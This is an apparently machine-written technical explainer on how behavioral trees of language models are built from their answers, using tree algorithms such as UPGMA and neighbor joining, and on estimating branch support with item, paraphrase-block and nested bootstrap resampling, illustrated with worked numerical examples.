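# Bootstrap and resampling support for behavioral trees of language models

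## How a tree of language models is built from their answers

A behavioral tree of language models is a branching diagram that places models with similar answers near each other. Researchers ask every model the same questions, measure how much each pair of models differs, and feed the differences to a tree-building algorithm, usually one that biologists devised for comparing species. They use answers partly because companies that sell access to their models disclose little about how they trained them or which model they derived from which, while anyone with access can collect answers. If one developer's models share a branch, readers may infer that the developer has given them a common character.

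The tree depends on the questions, and an equally reasonable set might have placed some models elsewhere. Biologists face the same problem when they infer a tree from a limited stretch of DNA. They usually check the tree with the bootstrap, in which they draw a new data set at random from the old one, rebuild the tree and repeat this many times. They then report the share of rebuilt trees that contain each branch, called its branch support. Knowing how answers are turned into branches helps explain what this support could mean for language models.

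### From answers to distances

Researchers build the tree from a table of answers, with one row per model and one column per item. An item is a question, prompt or forced choice that every model receives. A cell can hold a single answer or, if researchers repeated the item, the share of times the model gave each answer.

In a small made-up example, models A1 and A2 come from one developer, B1 comes from another, and each answers the same 100 yes/no items once. Because there are only two possible answers, either all three models agree on an item or exactly one differs from the other two, so four counts are enough to compute every distance.

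| Pattern | Items | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 70 | none |
| B1 alone | 13 | A1–B1, A2–B1 |
| A2 alone | 9 | A1–A2, A2–B1 |
| A1 alone | 8 | A1–A2, A1–B1 |

The simplest distance between two models is the share of items on which they differ. A1 and A2 differ when one of them disagrees with both other models, which happens on 9 + 8 = 17 items, so their distance is 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.21 for A1 and B1 and 0.22 for A2 and B1. These three numbers form the distance matrix.

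Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2025), in *PhyloLM*, built trees for 156 models using a distance from population genetics. They treated each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each completion as an allele, one of the variants in which a gene occurs. Just as a geneticist records how common each allele is in a population, they recorded how often each model continued a prompt in each way. They took their prompts from web pages about mathematics and from solutions to programming problems, cutting each text off at a random point between the 20th and the 100th character. They wanted prompts on which models vary moderately, because a prompt can't help group models if they all complete it the same way, as they do with "May the force be with", or if no two models ever match. After testing different numbers of prompts, they settled on 128 prompts with 32 completions each, or 4,096 short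 queries per model.

Models split text into tokens, the units they generate, in different ways. One model may produce "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" followed by "den", so comparing first tokens would count these as different answers. Yax and colleagues therefore compared the first four characters of the completion, which are "Bide" in both cases.

Write $P_1(a|g)$ for the share of model 1's completions of prompt $g$ that begin with the four characters $a$. The similarity of two models, after a formula by the geneticist Masatoshi Nei, is

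$$S = \frac{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a|g)^2\right)\left(\sum_g \sum_a P_2(a|g)^2\right)}}$$

For a single prompt, the numerator is the chance that a random completion from one model matches a random completion from the other. The denominator adjusts for how often two random completions from the same model match, so that S is 1 when the models have the same distribution of completions and 0 when they never give the same one. For example, if model 1 gives one completion 24 times out of 32 and another 8 times, and model 2 gives each of them 16 times, the numerator is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, the denominator is √(0.625 × 0.5) ≈ 0.559, and S is about 0.89. With many prompts, the sums run over all of them before the division. A prompt on which both models give dozens of different completions therefore adds little to the numerator or denominator, and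 prompts with consistent answers carry more weight.

The distance is D = −log S, which is 0 for identical models and grows without limit as S approaches 0. For yes/no items with one answer each, every P is 0 or 1, so S is the share of items on which two models agree. The similarities between the three invented models are 0.83, 0.79 and 0.78, so the distances are about 0.19, 0.24 and 0.25. Simple counting puts the pairs in the same order.

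Other studies measure the distance between models differently. *CCD-Bench* (2025) compares how 17 models distribute their choices over cultural clusters, using a symmetrized Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to single-token outputs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) converts each of a model's traces into a vector of 384 numbers, averages the vectors and takes the angle between two models' averages. None of these is the only correct distance, and two of them can rank the same pairs of models differently. In each case, the tree algorithm receives only the finished matrix of distances, so it treats a distance of 0.17 the same whether it came from 100 items or 10,000.

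### Average linkage

Average linkage, which biologists call UPGMA, is the simpler of the two common algorithms. It starts with each model in its own cluster and merges the two closest clusters. It then computes the distance from the new cluster to each remaining one as the mean distance over all pairs of models with one from each cluster. It repeats these steps until one cluster is left, and the merges, in order, form the tree.

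In the example the smallest distance is 0.17, so A1 and A2 merge first. The distance from this cluster to B1 is the mean of 0.21 and 0.22, so B1 joins at 0.215. Each merge is usually drawn at half its distance, which puts the first at a height of 0.085 and the second at 0.1075. Since only one model can stand alone on an item, A1 and A2 merge first exactly when B1 stands alone most often. The first developer's models are grouped together here because B1 stands alone on 13 items and the other two on 9 and 8.

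Average linkage places all models at the same distance from the root, which hides some real differences. A1 and A2 get branches of equal length even though A2 is alone in its answer slightly more often. The distortion can be larger with many models, and researchers sometimes report the cophenetic correlation, which compares the original distances with the heights at which pairs meet in the tree. *One Token Is Enough* reports a value of 0.886, a fairly close fit. This measures fit only to the distances from one set of prompts, so a tree can match its distance matrix almost perfectly and still change shape when the prompts change.

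### Neighbor joining

The even spacing becomes a problem when some models have drifted much further than others. A small or heavily fine-tuned model may give many answers that no other model gives, which makes it distant from every other model, even its siblings. *The Neighbor-joining Method* (Saitou and Nei, 1987) proposed an algorithm that allows branches of unequal length. It starts from a star, with every model attached to one central point, and at each step joins the pair that gives the smallest total branch length.

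In the form set out by Fernández, Segura-Alabart and Serratosa (2023), in *The MultiFurcating Neighbor-Joining Algorithm for Reconstructing Polytomic Phylogenetic Trees*, the algorithm computes a score for each pair of models i and j:

$$Q_{ij} = (N-2)\,D_{ij} - R_i - R_j$$

Here N is the current number of models and joined nodes, and $R_i$ is the sum of the distances from i to all the others. The algorithm joins the pair with the lowest score. Subtracting the two sums gives a low score to pairs whose members are close to each other, given how far each is from everything else.

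Four more fictitious models show the effect. One developer made X1 and X2, and another made Y1 and Y2. X2 and Y2 are the eccentric ones.

| Pair | Distance | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| X1–X2 | 0.25 | −1.12 |
| Y1–Y2 | 0.25 | −1.12 |
| X1–Y1 | 0.13 | −1.06 |
| X1–Y2 | 0.28 | −1.06 |
| X2–Y1 | 0.28 | −1.06 |
| X2–Y2 | 0.43 | −1.06 |

Average linkage merges X1 with Y1, the closest pair, which prevents either developer's models from forming a group. Neighbor joining instead joins X1 with X2 (or Y1 with Y2, which has the same score and leads to the same tree). It replaces the joined pair, $i$ and $j$, with a new node $u$ and computes the distance from $u$ to any other model $k$ as half of $D_{ik} + D_{jk} - D_{ij}$, which gives a distance of 0.08 to Y1 and 0.23 to Y2. The algorithm then stops because the three remaining nodes can be arranged in only one way. The finished tree has short branches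 for X1 and Y1 (0.05 each), long branches for X2 and Y2 (0.20 each), and a branch of 0.03 between the two developers. Path lengths along this tree reproduce all six distances exactly.

Average linkage's pairing of X1 and Y1 is correct if the goal is to find the two models a user could swap with the least change in answers. Neighbor joining is meant to find the branching pattern that best accounts for all the distances together. The two algorithms can therefore disagree about a developer grouping even on identical data.

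### Roots and groups

Average linkage produces a rooted tree, in which the last merge is the root and all the models are below it. Neighbor joining produces an unrooted tree, which shows how the branches connect but doesn't identify a root. In a rooted tree, a group is the set of all models below some branch, which biologists call a clade. In an unrooted tree, a branch only divides the models into two sets, and biologists call this division a split. A developer grouping exists if one branch separates all of a developer's tested models from all the others.

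A nearest neighbor from the same family is weak evidence that the whole family shares a branch. In *One Token Is Enough*, among 163 models with at least one relative in the set, a model's nearest neighbor belonged to the same documented family in 59.5% of cases, against 18.4% by chance. But when the paper cut its average-linkage tree into 19 clusters, the clusters hardly matched the families. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, was 0.023. Part of the mismatch comes from a catch-all category of 17 models from unrelated vendors, which no tree could be expected to group together.

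Neighbor joining cannot group three models, because their only unrooted tree is a three-pointed star. In the example, the branch lengths are 0.08 for A1, 0.09 for A2 and 0.13 for B1, each equal to the share of items on which that model alone differed from the other two. A pair appears only when the tree is given a root. One convention is midpoint rooting, which places the root halfway along the path between the two most distant leaves. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses it for its neighbor-joining tree of model families. In the example, the most distant leaves are A2 and B1, which are 0.22 apart. The midpoint is 0.11 from B1, on B1's own branch, so A1 and A2 are again paired.

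The root of the tree has to be guessed separately from the branching, and it can be wrong even when the branching is right. Yax and colleagues tested their method on five models descended from Mistral 7B, an open model, whose makers had disclosed their ancestry. With the mathematics prompts, they recovered the true tree. The code prompts gave the same branching but put the root at the wrong node. They left their larger trees unrooted.

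### A full set of branches from any input

Neighbor joining and average linkage both produce a full tree whatever answers the models gave. *Combinatorial and Computational Investigations of Neighbor-Joining Bias* defines the input of neighbor joining as any symmetric table of non-negative dissimilarities, and the output as a binary tree, in which every internal node connects exactly three branches. Average linkage keeps merging pairs of clusters until one is left. For 20 models, average linkage always yields 18 groups besides the full set, and neighbor joining always yields 17 internal branches.

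Suppose A1, A2 and B1 had answered all 100 items by tossing coins. Each pair would differ on about 50 items, but the three counts would rarely be equal, and average linkage would merge the closest pair first. By symmetry, about one time in three that pair would be A1 and A2, two models from the same developer. Someone who saw only the branching could not tell whether the grouping reflected real differences. With more models, chance is less likely to group all of one developer's models together, but the tree would still have branches that reflect only chance.

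Exact ties don't stop the process either. Fernández and colleagues reran neighbor joining on genetic distances among nine brown bears and found a tie at the fifth step that led to two different trees, depending on which pair was joined first. Software commonly breaks such ties by the order of the rows in the input file. Their modified algorithm instead joins all the tied branches at one node, which shows that the order is unresolved. It does this only for exact ties. If two scores differ in the fourth decimal place, it resolves them into separate branches, as the original algorithm does.

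*Why neighbor-joining works*, by Mihaescu, Levy and Pachter, restates Atteson's theorem that neighbor joining recovers the true tree, if one exists, when every measured distance is off by no more than half the length of the tree's shortest branch. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is hard to meet when branches are short. If the shortest branch is 0.02, each distance must be accurate to within 0.01, but a distance near 0.2 estimated from 100 independent yes/no items has a standard error of about 0.04.

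### Why the tree need not be a family tree

Biologists read an internal node as an extinct common ancestor. Yax and colleagues point out that this reading doesn't work for language models, because the ancestors are often still in use and appear in the same answer table as their descendants. Mistral 7B is the parent of OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha, but the algorithm places all three at the tips, as if none descended from another. Fast-evolving viruses pose a similar problem. *Live neighbor-joining* (Telles, Araújo and colleagues, 2018) changed the algorithm so that a sampled genome can occupy an internal node. In its tree of 20 Zika genomes, seven were placed as ancestors of others.

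Models can also resemble each other without shared ancestry. Yax and colleagues found the OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW models near one another and pointed to their training data, since different developers had trained them on their own versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. In *CCD-Bench*, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 join at a divergence of 0.0032, almost the same as the 0.0033 between Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The prompt format also affects a model's position. When Yax and colleagues put all their models into one tree, Mistral 7B used as a plain text-completer was not near the same model used through a chat interface, which wraps each prompt in extra markers. The tree therefore reflects how models behave under given conditions, and ancestry is one of several causes of that behavior.

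The tree alone is not enough to support claims about evolution. A long branch shows only that a model's outputs differ a lot from the others', and estimating a rate of evolution would also require dates. *LLM DNA* nevertheless interprets the longer branches of the Qwen and Gemma families as a sign that they evolve faster than Llama.

A grouping by developer can be worth knowing about even if it doesn't show descent, as long as it comes from the models and not the questionnaire. In the three-model example, a small change in the answers would have changed the grouping. If three of the 13 items that isolated B1 had isolated A2 instead, B1 would have stood alone on 10 items and A2 on 12, and average linkage would have joined A1 with B1. If B1 had stood alone on 25 items, the branching would have been the same, with only a longer branch above the pair. The 100 items were one selection of many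 that someone could have written, and another 100 might give a different grouping.

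## Bootstrapping the items: how branch support is computed

The most direct check on the grouping of A1 and A2 would be to write another 100 items, give them to all three models and build a second tree. That costs money, and a company may have withdrawn one of the models. The bootstrap needs only the answers that researchers already have.

### From Efron to Felsenstein

*Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) describes a way to estimate how much a quantity computed from n observations would vary from one sample to the next when there is no formula for this. The method treats the sample as if it were the whole population. The researcher draws n observations from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and recomputes the quantity. After many rounds, the spread of the recomputed values estimates the spread across real samples. Each observation has to be put back because drawing 100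 observations from 100 without replacement would only return the original sample in a different order.

In his simplest example, every observation is 0 or 1. The three-model table has 100 items, and on 13 of them B1 is the only model that differs. If those 13 items count as 1 and the rest as 0, the number of 1s in a resample follows a binomial distribution with mean 13 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.13 × 0.87) ≈ 3.4.

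A tree is harder to bootstrap because it isn't a single number and the data behind it form a table. According to Soltis and Soltis (2003), in *Applying the Bootstrap in Phylogeny Reconstruction*, Penny, Foulds and Hendy applied the bootstrap to trees in 1982, but Felsenstein (1985) formally proposed this use in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*. His table had a row for each species and a column for each character, meaning a trait or a position in a DNA sequence. He argued for resampling the columns and keeping all the species. He reasoned that characters can be treated as independent random draws, even if they evolve in different ways, as long as we imagine the biologist picking each at random from a large pool. For language models, the pool would be all the items someone might have written, but the assumption of independent draws is less plausible when prompts are closely related.

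Felsenstein tried the method on ten fossil horses described by nine characters. A search for the tree with the fewest evolutionary changes found ten equally good trees, and the same four groups appeared in all of them. He then drew 50 resamples of the characters. One of the four groups appeared in 47 of the 50, but the other three each appeared in only about two-thirds. The agreement among the ten best trees had not shown how much those three groups depended on which characters were used.

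### The procedure

For a table of answers from language models, the item bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw n items at random, with replacement, from the n items in the table.
2. Make a new answer table from the drawn columns, using the same columns for every model. An item drawn twice appears twice.
3. Recompute the distance between every pair of models with the original formula.
4. Build a tree with the original algorithm.
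5. List every group in that tree.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are B trees.

The branch support of a group G is the share of the B trees that contain it:

$$\hat{p}(G) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[G \in \mathcal{T}_b]$$

$\mathcal{T}_b$ is the list of groups in the b-th tree, and the term in the sum is 1 if G is on the list and 0 if it isn't. If a developer's models form a group in 700 of 1,000 trees, the support is 0.70, or 70%. The match has to be exact, so a tree that groups a developer's five models with one model from outside the group adds 0 to the sum, as does a tree that scatters all five.

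Nobody has to copy columns to do this. Felsenstein pointed out that a program can give each column a weight equal to the number of times it was drawn. One of his sets of weights for 20 characters starts 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 2. It leaves out six characters, counts eight once and counts six twice. If the distance between two models is the share of items on which they differ, its value in a replicate is

$$D^*_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, d_{ij,k}$$

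where $w_k$ is the weight of item k and $d_{ij,k}$ is 1 if models i and j differ on it and 0 otherwise. With 100 items, a replicate leaves out about 37 on average. For the genetic distance that Yax and colleagues used, the weight multiplies a prompt's terms in the numerator and in both sums of the denominator, and the prompt keeps all 32 of its completions.

When a multiple-choice item takes up several yes/no columns, one per option, the bootstrap should draw those columns together. Felsenstein had the same problem with the horses, whose nine characters became 20 columns when recoded as yes/no. At Walter Fitch's suggestion, he recommended drawing nine times from the nine characters rather than 20 times from the columns.

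### One draw for all models

Step 2 is easy to get wrong in code. If a program draws a separate list of items for each model, the first column of the new table might hold A1's answer to item 7, A2's answer to item 52 and B1's answer to item 88. Comparing answers to different items doesn't measure whether the models agree.

Suppose each of the three models answers yes to half of the items. Answers to two unrelated items then differ half the time, so all three distances are near 0.50, no matter how closely the models agree. A1 and A2 would merge first in about a third of the replicates, the same as if the models had answered at random. In Soltis and Soltis's worked example, with four species and ten characters, the first replicate consists of columns 8, 10, 7, 4, 1, 10, 2, 8, 5 and 3, in that order for every species.

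Separate draws are correct if the data aren't paired, and Efron described them for two independent samples. Kim, Kim and Mortensen (2026) use separate draws in *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships*, with the support formula above and B = 1,000. The leaves of their tree are 49 human languages, not language models. They ran recordings of each language through a speech model trained to identify languages, and averaged the results into one vector of 1,280 numbers. For each replicate, they resampled the audio files within each language, recomputed the averages and built a new tree. The distance between two languages depends only on their two averages, so files don't have to be matched across languages.

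Mandarin, Cantonese, Korean and Japanese formed a group in every replicate that Kim and colleagues ran. They describe a second group, made up of Papuan, Oceanic and Australian languages, as robust, though it had 57% support and so was missing from 43% of their trees.

Some studies of language models also represent each model by an average over its outputs. If the models all answered the same items, each replicate should still use the same draw of items for every model. A replicate with many questions about money, for example, will tend to shift every model's average in a similar direction, and much of that shift cancels when the averages are compared. With separate draws it wouldn't cancel, and the distances between models would vary more than they would from one shared questionnaire to another.

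### Why averaging the distances doesn't work

Each of the B distance matrices needs its own tree, because averaging the matrices first would give only one tree and so no share of trees to report. The average weight of each item over many replicates is 1, as Efron notes for observations in general, so the averaged distances approach the original ones. In the three-model example they approach 0.17, 0.21 and 0.22, which give the original tree. With a distance such as −log S, the averages may differ slightly from the original distances.

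The distance matrix isn't enough for an item bootstrap either, because it doesn't record which items produced which differences. *The structural history of Eukarya* describes a workaround for a tree of proteomes, the full sets of proteins that organisms make. Recomputing the comparisons for each replicate would have taken too much computing, so the researchers randomly removed pairwise relationships from the matrix and built 10,000 trees. This tests how much the tree depends on particular distances, but it can't replace resampling the items, so anyone who wants to bootstrap a published tree of language models will need the answer table.

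### Support in the three-model example

B1 is the only one that differs from the other two on 13 items, A2 on 9 and A1 on 8. Let $N_B$, $N_2$ and $N_1$ be the same three counts in a bootstrap replicate. Average linkage pairs A1 with A2 whenever $N_B$ is larger than both $N_1$ and $N_2$, so the support for that pair is the probability that this happens.

The difference $N_B - N_2$ has a mean of 4, a variance of 13 + 9 − 4²/100 = 21.84 and a standard deviation of 4.67. The difference $N_B - N_1$ has a mean of 5, a variance of 13 + 8 − 5²/100 = 20.75 and a standard deviation of 4.56. Both differences have to be at least 1. Under a normal approximation with the usual half-unit correction for whole numbers, the cutoffs are (4 − 0.5)/4.67 = 0.75 and (5 − 0.5)/4.56 = 0.99 standard deviations below the means. The differences therefore meet this requirement with probabilities 0.77 and 0.84, respectively.

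Both events involve $N_B$, so the differences have a correlation of 0.60 and the probability that both events occur is about 0.70. It would be 0.65 if the events were independent.

With so few models, the exact value is also within reach. It is the sum of the multinomial probabilities

$$\frac{100!}{N_B!\,N_2!\,N_1!\,N_0!}\;0.13^{N_B}\,0.09^{N_2}\,0.08^{N_1}\,0.70^{N_0}$$

over all combinations in which $N_B$ is the largest of the three counts, where $N_0$ is the number of drawn items on which all the models agree. The sum is just under 0.70, so the approximation holds up well. In roughly three replicates out of ten, the tree doesn't clearly pair the first developer's two models.

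### Ties and missing answers

This result counts ties against the group. In about 7% of replicates, B1 shares the largest count with one or both of the other models, so the data don't determine which pair should merge first. Simmons and Norton (2014), in *Divergent maximum-likelihood-branch-support values for polytomies*, distinguish a strict rule, which requires a group to appear in every equally good tree, from a more lenient one that gives partial credit for appearing in some of them. In the example, the strict rule gives 0.70 and partial credit gives about 0.73.

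Some programs break ties by row order instead of giving partial credit or applying the strict rule. If A1 and A2 are the first two rows of the table, every tie goes in their favor and the support is about 0.77. Moving B1 to the top brings it back to 0.70. *Multiple UPGMA and Neighbor-joining Trees and the Performance of Some Computer Packages* compared 15 packages and found that five handled the problem, each in a different way. Researchers can avoid the bias by applying the strict rule or by shuffling the rows before building each tree, which on average gives the same result as partial credit.

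A program that must resolve every tree fully can report support for a branch that doesn't exist. Simmons and Norton simulated 100 data sets for four species whose true tree was a star, with no internal branch. One program gave the branch it drew an average support of 64.8% when it had to resolve every tree fully, and 54.1% when it could collapse branches of practically zero length. In 11 of the data sets, the second setting left the final tree unresolved, but the first still drew a branch, with support as high as 94.5%. Average linkage has the same risk, but these percentages won't carry over to it because the program looked for the most probable tree and didn't use distances.

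Researchers also need a rule for missing answers, because models sometimes refuse a question or return text that can't be scored. They can drop the item for all models, which keeps every comparison on the same items but may discard a lot of data. They can also compute each distance from the items that both models answered. In each replicate, they then have to divide the weighted number of differences by the weighted number of jointly answered items, not by n, and the distance will be unstable for a pair with few such items. A third option is to treat refusal as another answer. This makes sense if refusing is part of the behavior under study, but two models may then be paired mainly because they refuse the same questions.

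Whichever rule they choose, researchers should apply it inside every replicate and draw from the full list of items, including the incomplete ones. The bootstrap doesn't correct for answers that are missing non-randomly. Simmons and Norton list non-randomly missing data as one of the known causes of inflated support in biology, and refusals are unlikely to be random because they depend on the question's topic.

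### Too few replicates and too few items

A support value from a finite number of replicates has a Monte Carlo error, which comes only from the random draws. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}$$

For a support of 0.7 and 1,000 replicates, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points. With 100 replicates it is 4.6 points, so a second run of the same analysis could easily give 65% or 75%. Simmons and Norton checked the formula by rerunning several programs with 100 different random seeds and 1,000 replicates per run. In one data set with an average support of 70.9%, the standard deviation was 1.41 points, close to the predicted 1.44. The formula failed for a fast shortcut whose replicates aren't independent. In one case the standard deviation was 4.55 points instead of the predicted 1.53.

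The standard error is largest when support is near 50%. Kumar, Stecher and colleagues (2024) calculate in *MEGA12*, a paper describing a widely used tree-building program, that a standard error of 2.5 points takes 75 replicates when support is 95% but 390 when it is near 50%. Their software can start with 25 replicates and add more until every branch has a standard error below 5 points. This is useful in biology, where a single tree can take a long time to compute. Rebuilding a distance tree of a few dozen language models takes very little time and no new queries, so there is hardly any reason to stop at 100 replicates.

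More replicates bring the estimated support closer to the value that infinitely many would give, but that value can itself be low. Suppose A1 and A2 agree on all 100 items and B1 alone differs on two of them. A replicate contains the pair unless it includes neither of those two items, so the support is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, and a million replicates would still give 0.87. Felsenstein derived this formula for data without conflicts and found that three supporting characters are enough to raise a group's support above 95%.

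Efron showed that extra replicates can add little when the data are scarce. He used the bootstrap to estimate the typical error of a median from samples of 13 observations, and repeated this for 200 samples. With 100 replicates per sample, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.32. He calculated that infinitely many replicates would have lowered it only to 0.31, so almost all of the variation came from which 13 observations were in the sample.

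The same holds for the 100 items in the three-model example. Moving three items from B1's count to A2's would break up the pair in the original tree and, by the same normal approximation, cut the pair's support to about 0.25. Three items is less than one standard deviation of B1's count, so a second questionnaire could easily produce this change. With 1,000 replicates, support values of 0.70 and 0.25 would each have a Monte Carlo error of about 1.4 percentage points.

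## Which source of variation to resample: items, wordings, repeated answers or comparisons

The item bootstrap varies only the choice of questions. A new questionnaire could also word the same questions differently, and even repeating the old one would produce some different answers, because models usually generate text partly at random. Researchers can resample questions, wordings or repeated answers, and the support for a branch then measures how consistently it appears when that source varies.

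Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 political statements, in English, Spanish and French, with four runs in each language. GPT-3.5 scored 2.1 units further to the right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English. Resampling the items gave a 95% interval of 0.2 to 4.5 for this shift, and the standard deviation across the four runs was just under 1. But when they reworded the statements by machine-translating them into German and back, the shift disappeared (−0.03). They collected the reworded answers in separate sessions, which may explain part of the change. Still, resampling only items or only runs would not have revealed that the shift could disappear.

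For a tree, the choices are as follows.

| What varies between replicates | Question that the support answers |
|---|---|
| Topics | Would the group survive a questionnaire on other topics? |
| Items | Would it survive other questions of the same kind? |
| Wordings | Would it survive other phrasings of the same questions? |
| Repeated answers | Would it survive a second run of the same prompts? |
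| Comparisons | Would it survive other pairings of the same options? |

To resample wordings, researchers can keep every item and, in each replicate, randomly pick one paraphrase of each to use for all models. This doesn't work for instructions that accompany every item, because changing them alters the whole questionnaire at once. With only two sets of instructions, building a tree from each is more useful.

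A model that answers consistently across runs may still answer differently when the instructions are reworded. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models 157 items from seven psychological instruments, five times in English and five times in Chinese. Answers varied much less between runs of the same model than between different models. Under a second set of instructions with a similar meaning, GPT-5.4's answers changed relatively little, but some other models' answers changed more. The tests with the two sets of instructions were about two months apart, so model updates could also have contributed to the changes.

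### Drawing related prompts together

Suppose a researcher writes 40 questions and ten paraphrases of each, which makes 400 prompts. If two models differ on one paraphrase, they will probably differ on most of the other nine. A bootstrap that draws the 400 prompts one by one does not account for this correlation. The chance that a replicate contains no version of a given question is about 0.00004, so practically every replicate includes all 40 questions. If the researcher instead draws whole questions, each with its ten paraphrases, that chance rises to 0.36, and the replicates vary in which questions they include.

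The loss of information depends on the number of prompts per question, m, and the correlation r between two prompts from the same question. The variance of an average over m prompts contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. If each prompt has variance $\sigma^2$, this gives

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)r]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the prompts were independent. With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 400 prompts carry about as much information as 400/5.5 ≈ 73 independent ones. Writing 100 paraphrases per question would raise this only to 79, and no number of paraphrases could raise it above 80, so the researcher would do better to write more questions.

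Under the formula, any two prompts from the same question are equally correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a statistical model with one random effect per cluster of questions implies the same correlation structure. For a tree, r should measure how consistently two models differ across paraphrases, which need not equal the correlation between one model's answers to them.

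In the three-model example, the support for grouping A1 with A2 was 0.70. If the 100 items were ten questions with ten paraphrases each, and r were 0.5, the variances in that calculation would be 5.5 times as large. Under the normal approximation, the support would then be a little over 0.5. This figure is rough because ten questions are very few to resample.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors that allow for related questions with ones that don't. Allowing for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Squaring that gives a design effect of about 3.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 and means the 2,500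 prompts are worth about 700 independent ones. These figures are for accuracy scores, and a tree built from the same data could have a larger or smaller design effect.

The remedy is to draw each set of related prompts as a block. *MuSeToM* (2026) does this for a test in which models revise their beliefs about a story. Its 2,415 records come from 221 stories, and its bootstrap resamples stories, keeping each story's cues and answers together. Each comparison between humans and a model uses the same weights for both. If blocks differ in size, the number of prompts varies between replicates, so each distance needs to be divided by the number of prompts in that replicate.

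Prompts can be related without being paraphrases. Translations of the same prompt belong in one block, as do questions about the same passage and variants that a program made from one prompt by changing a name or a number. Another formula for the interval won't fix the problem if it also treats the questions as independent, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found for several standard methods.

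### A nested bootstrap

Many questionnaires have several levels, with items grouped into topics and several answers to each item. A bootstrap that resamples all of them works from the top down:

1. Draw as many topics as the questionnaire has, with replacement.
2. Within each drawn topic, draw as many items as it contains, with replacement. If a topic comes up twice, draw its items afresh each time.
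3. For each drawn item and each model, draw K answers with replacement from the model's K answers.
4. Compute the distances, build the tree and record its groups.

All models should share the draws in steps 1 and 2. Step 3 normally needs separate draws, because A1's third answer to an item has no special connection with B1's third answer. But models should share these draws too when their runs have something in common besides the items. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, simulated 30 participants per model and condition, and used a numbered seed to fix the stimuli each participant saw, so participants with the same seed saw the same stimuli whichever model played them. Bootstrapping a tree built from such data should involve drawing seeds, so that these participants stay together.

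Researchers seldom need all of these steps. The usual rule is to resample the highest level that the conclusion should generalize beyond, and keep everything below it intact. If the topics are a sample of many possible topics, researchers should draw topics and keep all the items and answers in each. If they chose the topics deliberately and only want to make claims about those topics, they should include every topic once and draw items within each. *MuSeToM* does this with its two source collections, drawing stories separately from each. Researchers who only want to know whether the same questionnaire would give the same tree again should keep the items fixed and vary the answers.

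A topic bootstrap is unreliable when there are few topics. With five topics, only 126 different combinations are possible. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) resamples examples to estimate accuracy on a single task, and whole tasks to estimate average accuracy across them. The top rank depended on which tasks were included. The model TGTree ranked first in 52% of the task resamples and Pause-2 in 42%, and leaving out a single task put Pause-2 ahead.

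The reason for keeping the lower levels intact is that their variation is already in the data. Miller splits the variance of an average score over n questions into two parts. If x is a model's expected score on a question and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its answers to question i, the variance with K answers per question is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

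Resampling questions alone captures both sources of variation, because a question's observed average depends on which question was drawn and on the randomness of its answers. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions, Var(x), is 1/12 and the mean answer variance is 1/6. With four answers per question, the two parts sum to 0.125. Resampling the answers as well would add another 0.031 on average, making the variance 25% too large.

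Pooling all the answers as if each came from a separate question causes the opposite error. If each of 100 questions has ten answers, a bootstrap that draws from all 1,000 answers will usually make the tree look too stable, because the table still has only 100 questions.

### How random answers inflate distances

Randomness in the answers also makes models look further apart than they are. Two copies of the same model that each say yes to an item 80% of the time will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if each answers once.

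Averaging several answers reduces this. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the two models' true probabilities of saying yes, and let $\hat p_i$ and $\hat p_j$ be the shares of yes in K answers. The expected squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat p_i-\hat p_j)^2] = (p_i-p_j)^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K} + \frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{K}$$

For the two copies, the expected squared difference is 0.32 with one answer each and 0.032 with ten. If a bootstrap then redraws the ten answers within each item, it adds noise a second time and raises this to about 0.061. The replicates therefore contain larger distances than the original table. Yax and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, although their 32 completions per prompt keep the effect small. On such items, two copies of one model would be about 0.39 apart with one completion each and about 0.015 apart with 32.

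If all the models are equally noisy, the noise adds about the same amount to every distance and doesn't change the branching on average. If A2 is noisier than A1 and B1, both of its distances grow, and average linkage may leave it out of its developer's group. Neighbor joining is less affected when the distance is the squared difference. Adding a constant to all of one model's distances lowers every pair's score Q by the same amount, so the algorithm still joins the same pairs and only makes that model's own branch longer. This holds for the expected distances, but chance can still change the tree.

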